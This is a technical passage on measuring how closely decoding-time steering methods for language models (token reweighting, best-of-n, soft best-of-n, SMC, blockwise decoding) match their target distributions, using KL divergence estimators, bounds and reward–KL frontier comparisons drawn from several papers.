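The main experiments measure how far a single guided response is from the target. Four of the six methods are token reweighting with a learned guide, and they differ in how the guide learns:

- Contrastive learning raises the guide on prefixes of approximate target samples and lowers it on prefixes that the current guide favours too much.
- Soft Q-learning penalizes violations of the recursion for soft values.
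- SIXO trains a classifier to tell prefixes of target samples from prefixes of reference samples.
- FUDGE predicts from a prefix whether the finished text will have the desired property.

The other two, PPO and distributional policy gradient (DPG), train the policy directly. PPO minimizes the reverse KL and DPG the forward KL. To keep the comparison fair, both use the same kind of network as the guides to learn a correction that is added to the reference model's log-probabilities.

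The toxic stories were 20 tokens long. For the reviews, GPT-2 Medium generated 10 tokens after "I bought this", and the target favoured text that a classifier labelled as a one-star review. The infilling results, again on TinyStories-33M, are averages over 2,000 continuations. All figures are in nats. The reverse KL, KL(decoder, target), is given before the forward KL, KL(target, decoder).

| Method | Toxic stories: reverse | forward | Reviews: reverse | forward | Infilling: reverse | forward |
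|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.93 | 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 31.35 | 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.71 | 1.98 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 20.34 | 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 | 60.93 | 19.85 |
| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.27 | 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.37 | 14.07 |

The guide's training method had a large effect. On toxic stories, FUDGE's reverse KL was nearly three times that of contrastive guidance. A perfect FUDGE guide would be the exact soft value for this target, so the whole difference comes from errors in learning. A likely cause is that FUDGE trains on the reference model's own completions, few of which are toxic, so its training data contain little of the text that is likely under the target.

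As expected, PPO ranks better by reverse KL than by forward KL. On toxic stories, it has the lowest reverse KL but a higher forward KL than contrastive guidance or DPG, which suggests that it gives too little probability to some of the target's responses. The contrast is sharper on infilling, where PPO's reverse KL is 4.6 nats lower than that of contrastive guidance but its forward KL is 5.2 nats higher. Ranking the methods by reverse KL alone would put PPO second on this task instead of fourth.

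Infilling was far harder than the other two tasks, probably because the target depends on ten specific tokens that the generated text must lead up to. DPG had the lowest KL divergence in both directions. It can train directly on exact samples, which are plentiful in this task, whereas PPO trains only on its own output. Zhao and colleagues conclude that DPG may be the better choice when exact samples are available and contrastive learning when they are not.

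The rankings are more reliable than the absolute values. For the toxic stories and reviews, Zhao and colleagues estimated log Z with 500 samples per run, took the midpoint between the two bounds, and used the median over all methods and random seeds as a common value. An error in this estimate would raise the KL divergence in one direction and lower it in the other by the same amount for every method, so the symmetrized KL would not change. On toxic stories, the symmetrized KL is nearly equal for contrastive guidance (2.18), DPG (2.21) and PPO (2.30). The averages used 2,000 decoder responses and 2,000 exact samples, and sampling error was generally 0.05 to 0.10 nats. Collecting the exact samples took several hours for the toxic stories and less than an hour for the reviews.

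It is hard to say whether 1.1 nats is a lot, because the comparison has no row for the unsteered reference model and so doesn't show how much of the original distance guidance removed. By Pinsker's inequality, a forward KL of 1.07 guarantees only that the total variation distance is at most 0.73, which still allows very different distributions. However, the two bounds nearly met at 500 samples, so choosing one of 500 guided responses at random, with probability proportional to weight, came close to sampling the target exactly. This is strong evidence that a good guide and enough samples can reach the target, at least for responses of 10 to 20 tokens from models that were small by 2024 standards.

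The forward KL also roughly indicates how many samples such a correction needs. Loula and colleagues cite a theorem that the number grows exponentially with KL(target, decoder). Exponentiating the figures in the table gives about 3 samples for contrastive guidance on toxic stories. On infilling, it gives about 130 for DPG, 7,000 for contrastive guidance and 400 million for FUDGE.

### Larger models and samplers with implicit probabilities

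q(y) cannot be computed for SMC, soft best-of-n and other methods that choose among candidates, because the same response can come from too many different batches to enumerate. Loula and colleagues face this problem with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They also lack exact samples, which they consider impractical to obtain for their tasks. They estimate log Z − KL(decoder, target), which they call approximation quality. For a KL-regularized target, this equals the score J/β.

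Loula and colleagues estimate log Z with Zhao and colleagues' lower bound. For each run of the sampler, they take the logarithm of the average weight, or of its SMC counterpart, and then average these logarithms over runs. The result underestimates log Z by an amount that shrinks as the number of particles grows. Since log Z is the same for every sampler on a given problem, they interpret a higher estimate as a smaller divergence.

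The bias remains after log Z cancels, and it can differ between samplers. In the four-response example, this method estimates the score of soft best-of-2 as 1.114, but the actual score is 1.165. A decoder with computable probabilities has no such bias, so one that scored 1.14 would rank above soft best-of-2 despite being further from the target. Small differences in estimated quality are therefore weak evidence that one method is closer to the target, particularly when the methods work differently.

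Hard constraints cause a second difficulty, since the reverse KL is infinite for any sampler that can return an invalid output. Loula and colleagues therefore evaluate a version of each sampler that restarts until it returns a valid output, and they correct for the share of runs that succeed. This makes the divergence finite but removes any penalty for failing. A sampler that fails 99% of the time would have a divergence of zero if its valid outputs followed the target distribution.

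Loula and colleagues compared three samplers, each with 10 particles. All three use a grammar, if one is available, to block invalid tokens during generation. Blocking tokens one at a time distorts the distribution because it does not account for how much of each prefix's probability later blocking will remove. Reranking does not correct this distortion and weights finished candidates only by a further check, such as a test run of the code. Importance sampling also corrects the weights for the distortion. SMC does the same and also resamples unfinished candidates. For each domain, they ran each sampler 100 times on the problem with the median accuracy.

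Weight correction significantly improved the estimated quality in all four domains, and resampling improved it further in two. The table also shows the average score over each whole domain. This score is accuracy in every domain except molecules, where it measures how drug-like the molecule is.

| Domain | Reranking | Importance sampling | SMC | Resampling significantly closer to target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
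| Planning goals | 0.289 | 0.257 | 0.419 | Yes |
| Molecules | 0.392 | 0.404 | 0.577 | No |
| Data-science code | – | 0.346 | 0.407 | Yes |
| Database queries | 0.581 | 0.618 | 0.620 | No |

Loula and colleagues describe the trends in quality and performance as consistent. This holds for database queries, where weight correction improved both and resampling improved neither. The other domains fit less well. On molecules, resampling produced its largest performance gain, 0.173, without significantly changing estimated quality. On planning goals, weight correction brought the output closer to the target but did not raise accuracy. Part of the mismatch may arise because quality was estimated on single problems, while performance was averaged over each domain. Loula and colleagues used single problems because log Z differs between problems. However, log Z cancels when two samplers are compared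 on the same problem, so they could have averaged the differences between samplers over the whole domain.

They also tested whether the outputs with the highest estimated probability under the target were the best ones. The correlation between an output's share of the total weight and its score was higher for SMC than for importance sampling with only the grammar on planning goals (0.79 versus 0.14), molecules (0.83 versus 0.22) and data-science code (0.37 versus 0.22), and the same on database queries (0.81). These results support the choice of target, since probable outputs tend to be good. They are weaker evidence about closeness to the target, because the grammar-only method lacks the extra checks.

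More recent work on SMC has moved towards other measures, such as the average log-probabilities used by Golowich and colleagues. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an explicit target that combines the language model with a reward, and evaluates its sampler by accuracy. With Qwen2.5-7B, the sampler solved 87.8% of HumanEval programming problems and 78.4% of MATH500 mathematics problems. A divergence would be hard to interpret for this sampler. Its SMC stage targets a language model with sharpened next-token probabilities, while a later correction step, applied to only some of the particles, targets one with sharpened whole-response probabilities. The output generally follows neither target, so a user could not expect more particles to eliminate the divergence from either.

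### When the estimates mislead

All of these methods rely on weights, and a few very large weights can dominate the average. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the exact error for the simplest case, in which N samples from a distribution q serve to estimate the target's probability of some event A. The mean squared error is

(1/N) × (sum over y in A of π*(y)²/q(y) − π*(A)²)

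and is at most (1 + χ²)/N, where χ² is the chi-square divergence of the target from q. Consider a reward of 1 for one response in 22,026 and 0 for all others, with β = 0.1. Then exp(r/β) is 22,026 for a rewarded response and 1 for any other, so Z is 2 and the target gives half its probability to rewarded responses. With 1,000 samples from the reference model, the typical (root-mean-square) error in estimating that half is 2.3.

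About 4% of runs include a rewarded response, and in those runs Ẑ is at least 23, although the true value is 2. The other 96% include none, so every weight is 1 and log Ẑ is exactly 0. If the decoder under evaluation is the reference model itself, the estimated reverse KL in these runs is zero, although the true value is 0.69 nats. There is no sign of this error in the runs, since the estimate is the same across responses and across runs.

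The effective sample size, the usual diagnostic, also fails here because it drops when the sampler finds a rewarded response. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, and it falls when a few samples dominate. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues, for instance, resample when it drops below a threshold. In the example, it is 1,000 out of 1,000 in the runs that miss every rewarded response and 1.1 in a run that finds one.

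Underestimating log Z always makes the reverse KL, KL(decoder, target), look too small, because it equals log Z minus an average over the decoder's own samples. The same error makes the forward KL look too large, so computing both can expose it. In the example, the true log Z is 0.69, while the lower bound averages 0.14 and the upper bound 1.65. This wide gap reveals the problem, but seeing it requires exact samples from the target, preferably several, because half of them have no reward and look just like the reference model's own samples.

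But exact samples become harder to get as β shrinks. Rejection sampling from the reference model takes an average of exp(r_max/β)/Z attempts per accepted response, where r_max is the highest possible reward. If the reward is a classifier's log-probability, a response rated 50% likely to be toxic is accepted half the time at β = 1 but only about once in 1,000 times at β = 0.1. Zhao and colleagues trained a guide for toxic stories at β = 0.1 (β = 10 in their notation, where β multiplies the reward). They had no exact samples for this setting, and present an example story instead of a divergence estimate.

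An identity in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) shows how fast the cost can rise. Let s = 1/β be the steering strength. Then

KL(π*, π_ref) = ∫ from 0 to s of t Var_t(r) dt

where Var_t(r) is the variance of the reward under the target at steering strength t. The number of attempts per exact sample is at least the exponential of this divergence. If the variance stayed at 1 throughout, the divergence would be 1/(2β²). That means at least 1.6 attempts at β = 1, about 3,000 at β = 0.25 and 5 × 10^21 at β = 0.1. The variance of a bounded reward eventually shrinks as the target concentrates on the best responses, so the growth slows down, but often only after exact sampling has become hopeless. The paper also proves a general lower bound on the divergence. It never exceeds a quarter of a nat, so it says little about strong steering.

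Longer responses also require more attempts. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that the number can reach 2^H for H tokens, even if the target never more than doubles the probability of any single token. For a toxic story of 20 tokens, that is about a million attempts. For long responses or strong steering, experimenters usually have only the lower bound. They can use it to rank the decoders they have tried, but not to detect a group of responses that all of those decoders missed.

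## Computing a decoder's KL divergence from the reference model

The KL divergence of a decoder from the reference model, KL(π, π_ref), is the penalty in the objective, and most published comparisons of decoders plot reward against it. Estimating it requires the probability that the decoder returns each response, but not Z or samples from the target. Token reweighting computes this probability during generation. Best-of-n, blockwise decoding and SMC choose among candidates and discard the rest, which makes the probability hard to compute, so experimenters usually have to use a bound on the divergence instead.

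### Adding up the divergence token by token

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum over tokens:

KL(π, π_ref) = E_π[sum over tokens of log(π(token | prefix) / π_ref(token | prefix))]

The simplest estimator draws responses from the decoder and averages these sums. It is unbiased but noisy. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, replace each token's log-ratio with its average over every token the decoder could have written at that point. That average is the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions:

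KL(π, π_ref) = E_π[sum over prefixes of KL(π(· | prefix), π_ref(· | prefix))]

The responses are still sampled, but each token's term is now an exact KL divergence, computed by summing over the vocabulary. The resulting estimate is also unbiased, and it can never be negative. The sum takes little computation compared with running the model, and a guided decoder needs even less because tokens it never considers contribute nothing.

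In the four-response example, a decoder with exact soft values at β = 1 has a KL divergence of 0.222 nats from the reference model. From a single response, the simple estimator gives 0.760 for 01, −0.240 for 10 or 11, and −1.240 for 00. Summing the exact token divergences along the response instead gives 0.351 if the first token is 0 and 0.023 if it is 1. This second method reduces the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.63 to 0.16.

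The gain was smaller on a real model. Amini and colleagues tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. Both estimators gave an average KL divergence of 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation of the overall average was 0.16 for the simple estimator and 0.11 for theirs, roughly the same reduction as doubling the number of responses.

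Amini and colleagues also state that the variance of their estimator is never higher than that of the simple one. This holds for each token's term but not always for the sum, because the simple estimator's errors at different tokens can cancel. Suppose a decoder for the four-response example avoids 00 and returns the other three responses equally often. Each is then 4/3 as likely as under the reference, so the simple estimator gives the correct 0.288 nats every time. Their estimator, which sums the exact token divergences, gives 0.750 after a first token of 0 and 0.057 after a first token of 1. The simple estimator also gives the exact divergence every time whenever a decoder matches the reference model restricted to valid responses, as in the bracket tasks.

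A third estimator, common in RLHF software, adds π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 to each response's log-ratio. The added term keeps every estimate non-negative and averages to zero if the decoder can produce every response that the reference model can. In the GPT-2 test, the estimator gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Amini and colleagues attribute the error to numerical instability and the noise to rare responses that tuning had made much less likely. If a guided decoder discards unlikely tokens, the added term averages to minus the total reference probability of the responses the decoder can no longer produce. For long responses, that probability is close to 1, so the estimate is nearly one nat too low.

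### Truncation, temperature and length

Sampling settings can move a decoder away from the reference model even without guidance. If a decoder keeps tokens that hold a share m of the reference model's probability and renormalizes, that step adds −log m to the KL divergence. Discarding 10% at every step adds 0.105 nats per token, or 21 nats over 200 tokens. Some experimenters avoid this by truncating the reference model in the same way, which leaves only the effect of the guide. Using either the full or the truncated reference model is reasonable, but the two give very different numbers, and a KL value is hard to interpret unless the paper says which one it used. If an experimenter truncates only the reference model, the divergence can be infinite.

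Temperature has a similar effect. Suppose every token is a choice between two candidates with reference probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Sampling the reference model at temperature 0.8 changes these to about 0.94 and 0.06, which adds 0.010 nats of KL divergence per token, or 2 nats over 200 tokens. The estimator must use the probabilities the decoder samples from, after any truncation and temperature.

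A decoder at temperature zero returns a single response y, so its KL divergence from the reference model is −log π_ref(y). This can be far higher than theory for the target policy suggests. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* proves that keeping rewards between 0 and B limits the exact target policy's KL divergence to the order of B/β, but the experiments use greedy-based decoding. When a decoder always takes the top-scoring token, −log π_ref(y) generally keeps growing with the length of the response, whatever the values of B and β.

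The divergence of a sampling decoder grows with length too, because it is a sum over tokens. A total of 8 nats is 0.25 nats per token in a 32-token response and about 0.03 in a 256-token response. Dividing by length makes responses of different lengths easier to compare, but the objective penalizes the total. If an experiment cuts off responses at a maximum length, it measures only the divergence up to the cutoff, which is at most the divergence of the finished responses.

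### Summing over hidden candidates

When a decoder chooses among complete candidates, its output probability is an average over every set of rivals that a response could face. For soft best-of-n, with w(y) = exp(r(y)/β), it is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × average of n w(y) / (w(y) + sum of the rivals' weights)

where the average runs over all possible sets of n − 1 rivals from the reference model.

With two candidates in the four-response example, the response 01 has one rival, which is 01 itself a quarter of the time, a response with reward 1 half the time, and 00 a quarter of the time. The fraction is 1, 1.462 and 1.762 respectively, and averages 1.421, so soft best-of-2 returns 01 with probability 0.25 × 1.421 = 0.355. Real responses have far too many possible rivals for this calculation. The average can be approximated by sampling some sets of rivals, but the KL divergence depends on its logarithm,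 and the logarithm of a noisy estimate tends to be too low.

### Best-of-n and its formula

The sum simplifies for ordinary best-of-n because only a response's reward rank matters. Let F(y) be the probability that a reference response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same reward, best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

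Many papers use a formula for the resulting divergence that depends only on n:

KL(best-of-n, π_ref) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model. Their proof places all responses along the interval from 0 to 1 in order of increasing reward, giving each a segment as long as its reference probability. Sampling from the reference model is then the same as picking a uniform random point and returning the response whose segment contains it. Best-of-n picks n points and returns the response at the rightmost one. The position v of that point has density n v^(n−1), and the KL divergence of this density from the uniform one is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. The decoder returns only the response, not the position within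 its segment, and discarding information cannot increase a KL divergence, so the decoder's divergence is at most this value.

In the four-response example, best-of-2 has a true KL of 0.158 nats, whereas the formula gives 0.193. Part of the gap comes from drawing the same response twice, which happens a quarter of the time. This alone would lower the KL to 0.174, the true value if all four rewards were different. The other 0.016 comes from the tie in reward between responses 10 and 11, which makes them behave like a single response with a longer segment.

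The formula is accurate when repeated draws are rare. Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap between the formula and the true KL divergence is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two reference responses are identical. For n = 100, this guarantees a gap below 0.01 nats if that probability is below about one in two million. Long, open-ended answers with a finely graded reward easily meet this condition.

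When the condition fails, the formula's error is unbounded. As n grows, the true divergence approaches −log of the reference probability of the best response, while the formula keeps rising with log n. The true divergence can also level off and then rise again. In one of Beirami and colleagues' examples, the best of five responses has a probability of 10^−4 and the others are equally likely. At n = 100, best-of-n nearly always returns the second-best response, and the true KL is about 1.4 nats, while the formula gives 3.6. The true value rises again once n approaches 10,000 and the best response starts to appear.

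### A better estimate for best-of-n

Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the reference probability ε of the response that best-of-n returned:

d(ε) = (1 − ε)^n × (log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n) + (1 − (1 − ε)^n) × log((1 − (1 − ε)^n)/ε)

The estimate treats the returned response as if it had the highest reward. Its first part applies the continuous calculation to all of the interval except a top segment of length ε, and its second part is the exact contribution of that segment. The estimate lies between zero and the old formula. If ε is the probability of the true best response, d(ε) is a proven upper bound. If ε is instead the probability of the returned response, Beirami and colleagues only conjecture that the average of d(ε) is an upper bound, though tens of thousands of random numerical tests support the conjecture.

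All four responses in the running example have the same reference probability, so the estimator has no sampling noise there:

| n | True KL | log n − (n − 1)/n | Beirami and colleagues' estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.158 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.636 | 0.616 |
| 10 | 1.131 | 1.403 | 1.187 |
| 100 | 1.386 | 3.615 | 1.386 |

By n = 10, the formula exceeds log 4 = 1.386, the largest divergence any policy over these responses can have from a uniform reference. The new estimator is only slightly more accurate than the formula at n = 2, but it is nearly exact at large n, where one response has most of the probability.

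Beirami and colleagues also tested the new estimator on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the model's own log-probability as the reward. For prompts with a nearly fixed answer, such as a question about the capital of France, the old formula was loose even at n ≈ 20. The new estimator gave much lower values, close to the proved bound.

The estimator ignores ties, which makes it unsuitable for rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose the reference model solves a mathematics problem half the time, in many different wordings. Best-of-32 is then almost always correct, and its true KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 2.50, and so does the estimator, because each particular solution has a tiny reference probability. If the decoder breaks ties at random, tied responses keep their reference proportions, so one can correct the estimator by treating them as a single response and setting ε to the share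 of reference samples with the same reward as the returned response. In this example, the corrected estimate is 0.69. Beirami and colleagues' second Gemma test probably has the same problem, because its reward is negative response length and many responses share a length.

A related decoder draws responses from the reference model one at a time until one reaches a reward threshold. If each response has probability p of reaching the threshold, the decoder's KL divergence from the reference model is −log p. Beirami and colleagues prove that one can estimate this divergence without bias, and without computing any probabilities, by the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n, where n is the number of failures before the first success. The estimate is 0 if the first response succeeds and 2.08 if the fifth is the first to succeed. At p = 0.1, the estimates average −log 0.1, or 2.30 nats.

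### Blockwise decoding

Blockwise decoding runs best-of-n once per block, so the chain rule gives a bound for it too. Beirami and colleagues prove that

KL(blockwise, π_ref) ≤ (expected number of blocks) × (log n − (n − 1)/n)

where the expectation is over the decoder's own responses. The bound doesn't depend on how the decoder scores its blocks or on how good the scores are. Halving the block length doubles it. Doubling the number of candidates adds up to log 2, or 0.69 nats, for every block.

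Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, show how large the bound becomes in practice. Their decoder, RMOD, uses a value network with a separate output for each objective, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. At each block it puts more weight on whichever objective is doing worst, then keeps the candidate with the highest weighted value. Son and colleagues ran it on a small Gemma model with responses of up to 256 tokens. They write that there is no straightforward way to evaluate the KL divergence of a blockwise decoder, and report the bound instead:

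| Candidates per block | Bound with 16-token blocks (nats) | Bound with 256-token blocks (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.87 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 9.43 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 18.11 | 1.94 |
| 16 | 27.73 | 3.02 |

Dividing the first column of bounds by the formula gives about 15 blocks per response, as expected. Doing the same for the second column gives about 1.6 blocks, but a response of at most 256 tokens fits in one. With one block, the bounds would range from 0.19 to 1.84 nats.

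RMOD's weights depend on the candidates it draws, so it is not best-of-n with a fixed reward. The KL bound of log n − (n − 1)/n still applies because it holds for every rule that picks one of n independent candidates. Such a rule can return a response from a given set only if at least one candidate is in that set. If the set has probability s under the reference model, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. Best-of-n reaches this limit for sets of its top-ranked responses, so no other rule can concentrate its output more.

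The gap between the true divergence and the bound depends on how predictable the text is. If the reference model gives a probability of one half to the highest-scoring next block, choosing among 16 candidates adds about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. Short blocks make repeated candidates more likely. With one-token blocks, the bound for 256 tokens and 16 candidates is 470 nats, even if most tokens are nearly certain under the reference model.

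One could tighten the estimate by applying Beirami and colleagues' estimator to each block, using the reference probability of the block the decoder kept, which the decoder already has. The sum over blocks would be an upper bound on average only if their conjecture holds.

### An entropy estimate for soft best-of-n

The sampler that converges to the target, soft best-of-n, has the best recent results. An earlier bound came from Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no candidate can have more than a share 1/(1 + (n − 1) exp(−R/β)) of the total weight, and it follows that

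KL(soft best-of-n, π_ref) ≤ log(n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−R/β)))

The bound depends on the range of the rewards but not on how common high rewards are. As n grows, the bound approaches R/β, which can be many times the true KL divergence. As β shrinks, it approaches log n, which exceeds the best-of-n formula by (n − 1)/n.

Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, use the weights themselves. (Their β is 1/β in the notation used here.) Let λ_i be candidate i's share of the total weight, which is also its chance of selection. For each set of candidates, calculate

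D = log n − H(λ), where H(λ) = −sum of λ_i log λ_i

H is the entropy of the selection probabilities. D ranges from 0, when all candidates have equal weight, to log n, when one candidate has all the weight. The average of D over sets of candidates is an upper bound on the sampler's divergence from the reference.

This follows from comparing soft best-of-n with a procedure that draws the same n candidates but picks one uniformly at random. Soft best-of-n is nλ_i times as likely to pick candidate i, so the KL divergence between the full procedures, including the rejected candidates, is the average of D. The uniform procedure returns an ordinary sample from the reference model. Ignoring the rejected candidates cannot increase the divergence, so the KL divergence of soft best-of-n's responses from the reference model is at most the average of D.

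Phan and colleagues show that soft best-of-n's divergence from the reference is at most the target's, for any n. They also show that the average of D exceeds the target's divergence from the reference by less than log 2, or 0.69 nats, however widely the weights vary. Their numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess is about 0.15 nats.

In the four-response example at β = 1, the bounds compare as follows:

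| | n = 2 | n = 4 | Limit as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| True KL of soft best-of-n | 0.046 | 0.117 | 0.222 |
| Average of D (Phan and colleagues) | 0.096 | 0.160 | 0.222 |
| log n − (n − 1)/n | 0.193 | 0.636 | no limit |
| Reward-range bound (Aminian and colleagues) | 0.566 | 1.046 | 2 |

The log 2 guarantee compares D with the target's divergence, not with that of the sampler at the chosen n. At n = 2 in this example, D is twice the sampler's true divergence. With very strong steering, the excess can approach one nat, because D approaches log n if no rewards tie, while the true divergence cannot exceed log n − (n − 1)/n. Both D and log n − (n − 1)/n are upper bounds, so the smaller is the safest choice.

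### The lower estimate and the tests on small spaces

Phan and colleagues' lower estimate uses the sum over rivals. For each response that soft best-of-n returns, they draw M fresh sets of n − 1 rivals, calculate the response's selection probability against each set, and average these probabilities. Multiplying the average by n gives an unbiased estimate of π(y)/π_ref(y). The logarithm of this estimate is too low on average, by Jensen's inequality, so averaging the logarithms over returned responses gives a lower bound that approaches the true value as M grows. The bound can be useless when M is small. With n = 2 and M = 1 in the running example, it averages −0.009 nats, while the true value is 0.046. Phan and colleagues replace a negative final average with zero, which is sensible but means the reported number is no longer strictly a lower bound on average.

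The first test uses eight possible outputs, few enough to calculate the true divergence by enumeration. In some cases high rewards go to outputs that the reference model already favours, and in others they go to rare ones. The average of D over 50,000 sets of candidates is close to the exact value in every case. The reward-range bound is the same for every reward pattern, even though rewarding rare outputs moves the policy much further from the reference.

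The second test measures how many sets of candidates are needed in practice. It uses bell-shaped distributions over 1,000 points, with targets between 1 and 12 nats from the reference. Averaging D over 16 sets was enough for a reliable upper bound, and 64 sets gave nearly the exact average. The noise was greatest for intermediate targets, about 4 nats from the reference. For this test, Phan and colleagues took the lower estimate as the true value, with M = 2,000 and 50,000 returned responses. Any remaining error would make that value too low, so the upper bound would look slightly safer than it is.

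Neither test involves a language model, but D should be easy to use with one. Every run of soft best-of-n already produces the weights, so averaging D over runs and prompts requires no extra sampling. A dedicated measurement with 64 sets of 16 candidates takes only 1,024 responses per prompt. But with 16 candidates and the settings of the second test, the lower estimate would take 1.5 billion reference responses for one prompt, so experimenters would have to reuse rivals or accept a small M and a loose bound.

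### Decoders without a tight estimate

SMC has neither a simple formula nor a test of this kind. The same response can arise through many resampling histories, and because particles interact at every step, the limit for picking one of n candidates does not apply. An upper bound does follow from the weights. The average of log Ẑ is a lower bound on J/β, as the previous section's argument about marked responses implies, and J/β is the expected reward over β minus the KL divergence from the reference. Rearranging gives

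KL(SMC, π_ref) ≤ E[r]/β − E[log Ẑ]

Both averages come from the sampler's own runs. Soft best-of-n is SMC with a single step, and in that case the bound equals the average of D. With a poor guide or many steps, log Ẑ varies widely and falls far below log Z on average, so the bound becomes loose. The bound also requires that the sampler use the true reward at the last step and draw its final output according to the weights. It therefore doesn't cover the version that Golowich and colleagues ran on mathematics problems, which returned the highest-scoring solution.

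For blockwise decoding and SMC alike, a good lower bound is the missing piece. One way to get it is to train an ordinary language model s to imitate the decoder. For any such model,

KL(π, π_ref) ≥ E_π[log s(y) − log π_ref(y)]

and the difference between the two sides is KL(π, s), so a better imitation gives a tighter bound. Son and colleagues trained such a model on RMOD's responses to 16,000 prompts, using 16 candidates per 16-token block, and measured its divergence from the reference at 8.48 nats. That is less than a third of the 27.73-nat bound for RMOD itself. It suggests that the bound is loose but doesn't prove it, because they averaged over the imitator's own responses. Averaging the same log-ratio over RMOD's responses would have given a lower bound on RMOD's divergence.

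## Reward-versus-KL curves

A decoder's mean reward and its KL divergence from the reference model give one point on a plot, and running the decoder at several steering strengths gives a curve. Experimenters vary 1/β for token reweighting, n for best-of-n, and the number of candidates per block for blockwise decoding. A trained policy normally needs another training run for each strength.

In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) avoid the extra training by mixing logits. They train one policy at a given β, then add λ times its logits to (1 − λ) times the reference model's to approximate the target for β/λ. The corresponding formula is exact for whole responses but only approximate when applied token by token. In the four-response example, mixing an exact policy for β = 1 with λ = 2 produces responses that start with 0 in 70.4% of cases, compared with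 79.0% for the β = 0.5 target. The mixture is 0.020 nats from that target.

### What distance from the frontier measures

The target traces the reward–KL frontier as β varies, and the slope at each point is β. In the four-response example, the target's reward is 2p and its KL is 2(log 2 + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)), where p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/β)).

For a single prompt, a decoder's distance from this curve has an exact meaning. Take the target with the same expected reward as the decoder π. The rewards cancel in the gap identity, leaving

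KL(π, that target) = KL(π, π_ref) − KL(that target, π_ref)

The horizontal distance from the decoder to the frontier equals the decoder's reverse KL from the target with the same expected reward, and no other value of β gives a closer target. The vertical distance is the shortfall in reward. It equals β times the decoder's reverse KL from the target with the same KL from the reference, where β is the value that defines that target.

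The next table applies this to three decoders in the four-response example. The mean-value decoder and soft best-of-2 both run at β = 1.

| Decoder | Reward | KL from reference | Frontier reward at that KL | Shortfall | Nats to nearest target | Nats to target at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-value guidance | 1.381 | 0.164 | 1.399 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.023 |
| Best-of-2 | 1.375 | 0.158 | 1.392 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
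| Soft best-of-2 | 1.211 | 0.046 | 1.213 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.075 |

An error in the KL can easily change these distances by more than their actual size. The standard formula gives best-of-2 a KL of 0.193 nats instead of 0.158. The frontier reward at 0.193 nats is 1.432, so best-of-2 appears to fall short by 0.057, more than three times the real shortfall.

Soft best-of-2 is almost on the frontier, yet it is the furthest of the three decoders from the target at β = 1. With only two candidates, it steers too weakly, and its output distribution is close to the target for β = 2.3 instead. A reward–KL curve can show that a decoder's reward is close to the highest possible at its KL, but not whether the decoder steers as strongly as the user's chosen β requires.

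### Estimating the frontier from reference samples

On a real model, the frontier has to come from samples. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from an exact expression for the reward that the target gains over the reference model:

E_π*[r] − E_π_ref[r] = β × (KL(π_ref, π*) + KL(π*, π_ref))

In the four-response example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.240 and 0.222, and their sum is the gain of 0.462. The gain also equals the covariance, under the reference model, between the reward and exp(r/β)/Z. Reference samples are therefore enough to estimate it:

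1. Draw N responses to a prompt from the reference model and score them.
2. For a chosen β, calculate each response's share of the total weight, λ_i, as in soft best-of-n.
3. Estimate the target's reward as the sum of λ_i r_i, and its KL as log N minus the entropy of the shares, which is Phan and colleagues' D.
4. Average both over prompts, then repeat with other values of β.

The same samples can be used for every β. Because D cannot exceed log N, a frontier estimated from 10,000 samples must end by 9.21 nats, even if the real one continues. The estimate becomes unreliable before that point, because finding one typical response from the target takes very roughly exp(KL) reference samples. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that curves from 10 or 100 samples per prompt were too low and ended early, while those from 1,000 and 10,000 nearly overlapped over most of the range.

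On average, the estimated frontier is never above the true one. This is because, on average, the estimated reward equals the reward of soft best-of-n with n = N, and D is at least as large as that sampler's KL. The sampler cannot be above the true frontier, and overstating its KL only moves its point to the right. A decoder well below the estimated frontier is therefore suboptimal, but one that reaches it may be suboptimal too.

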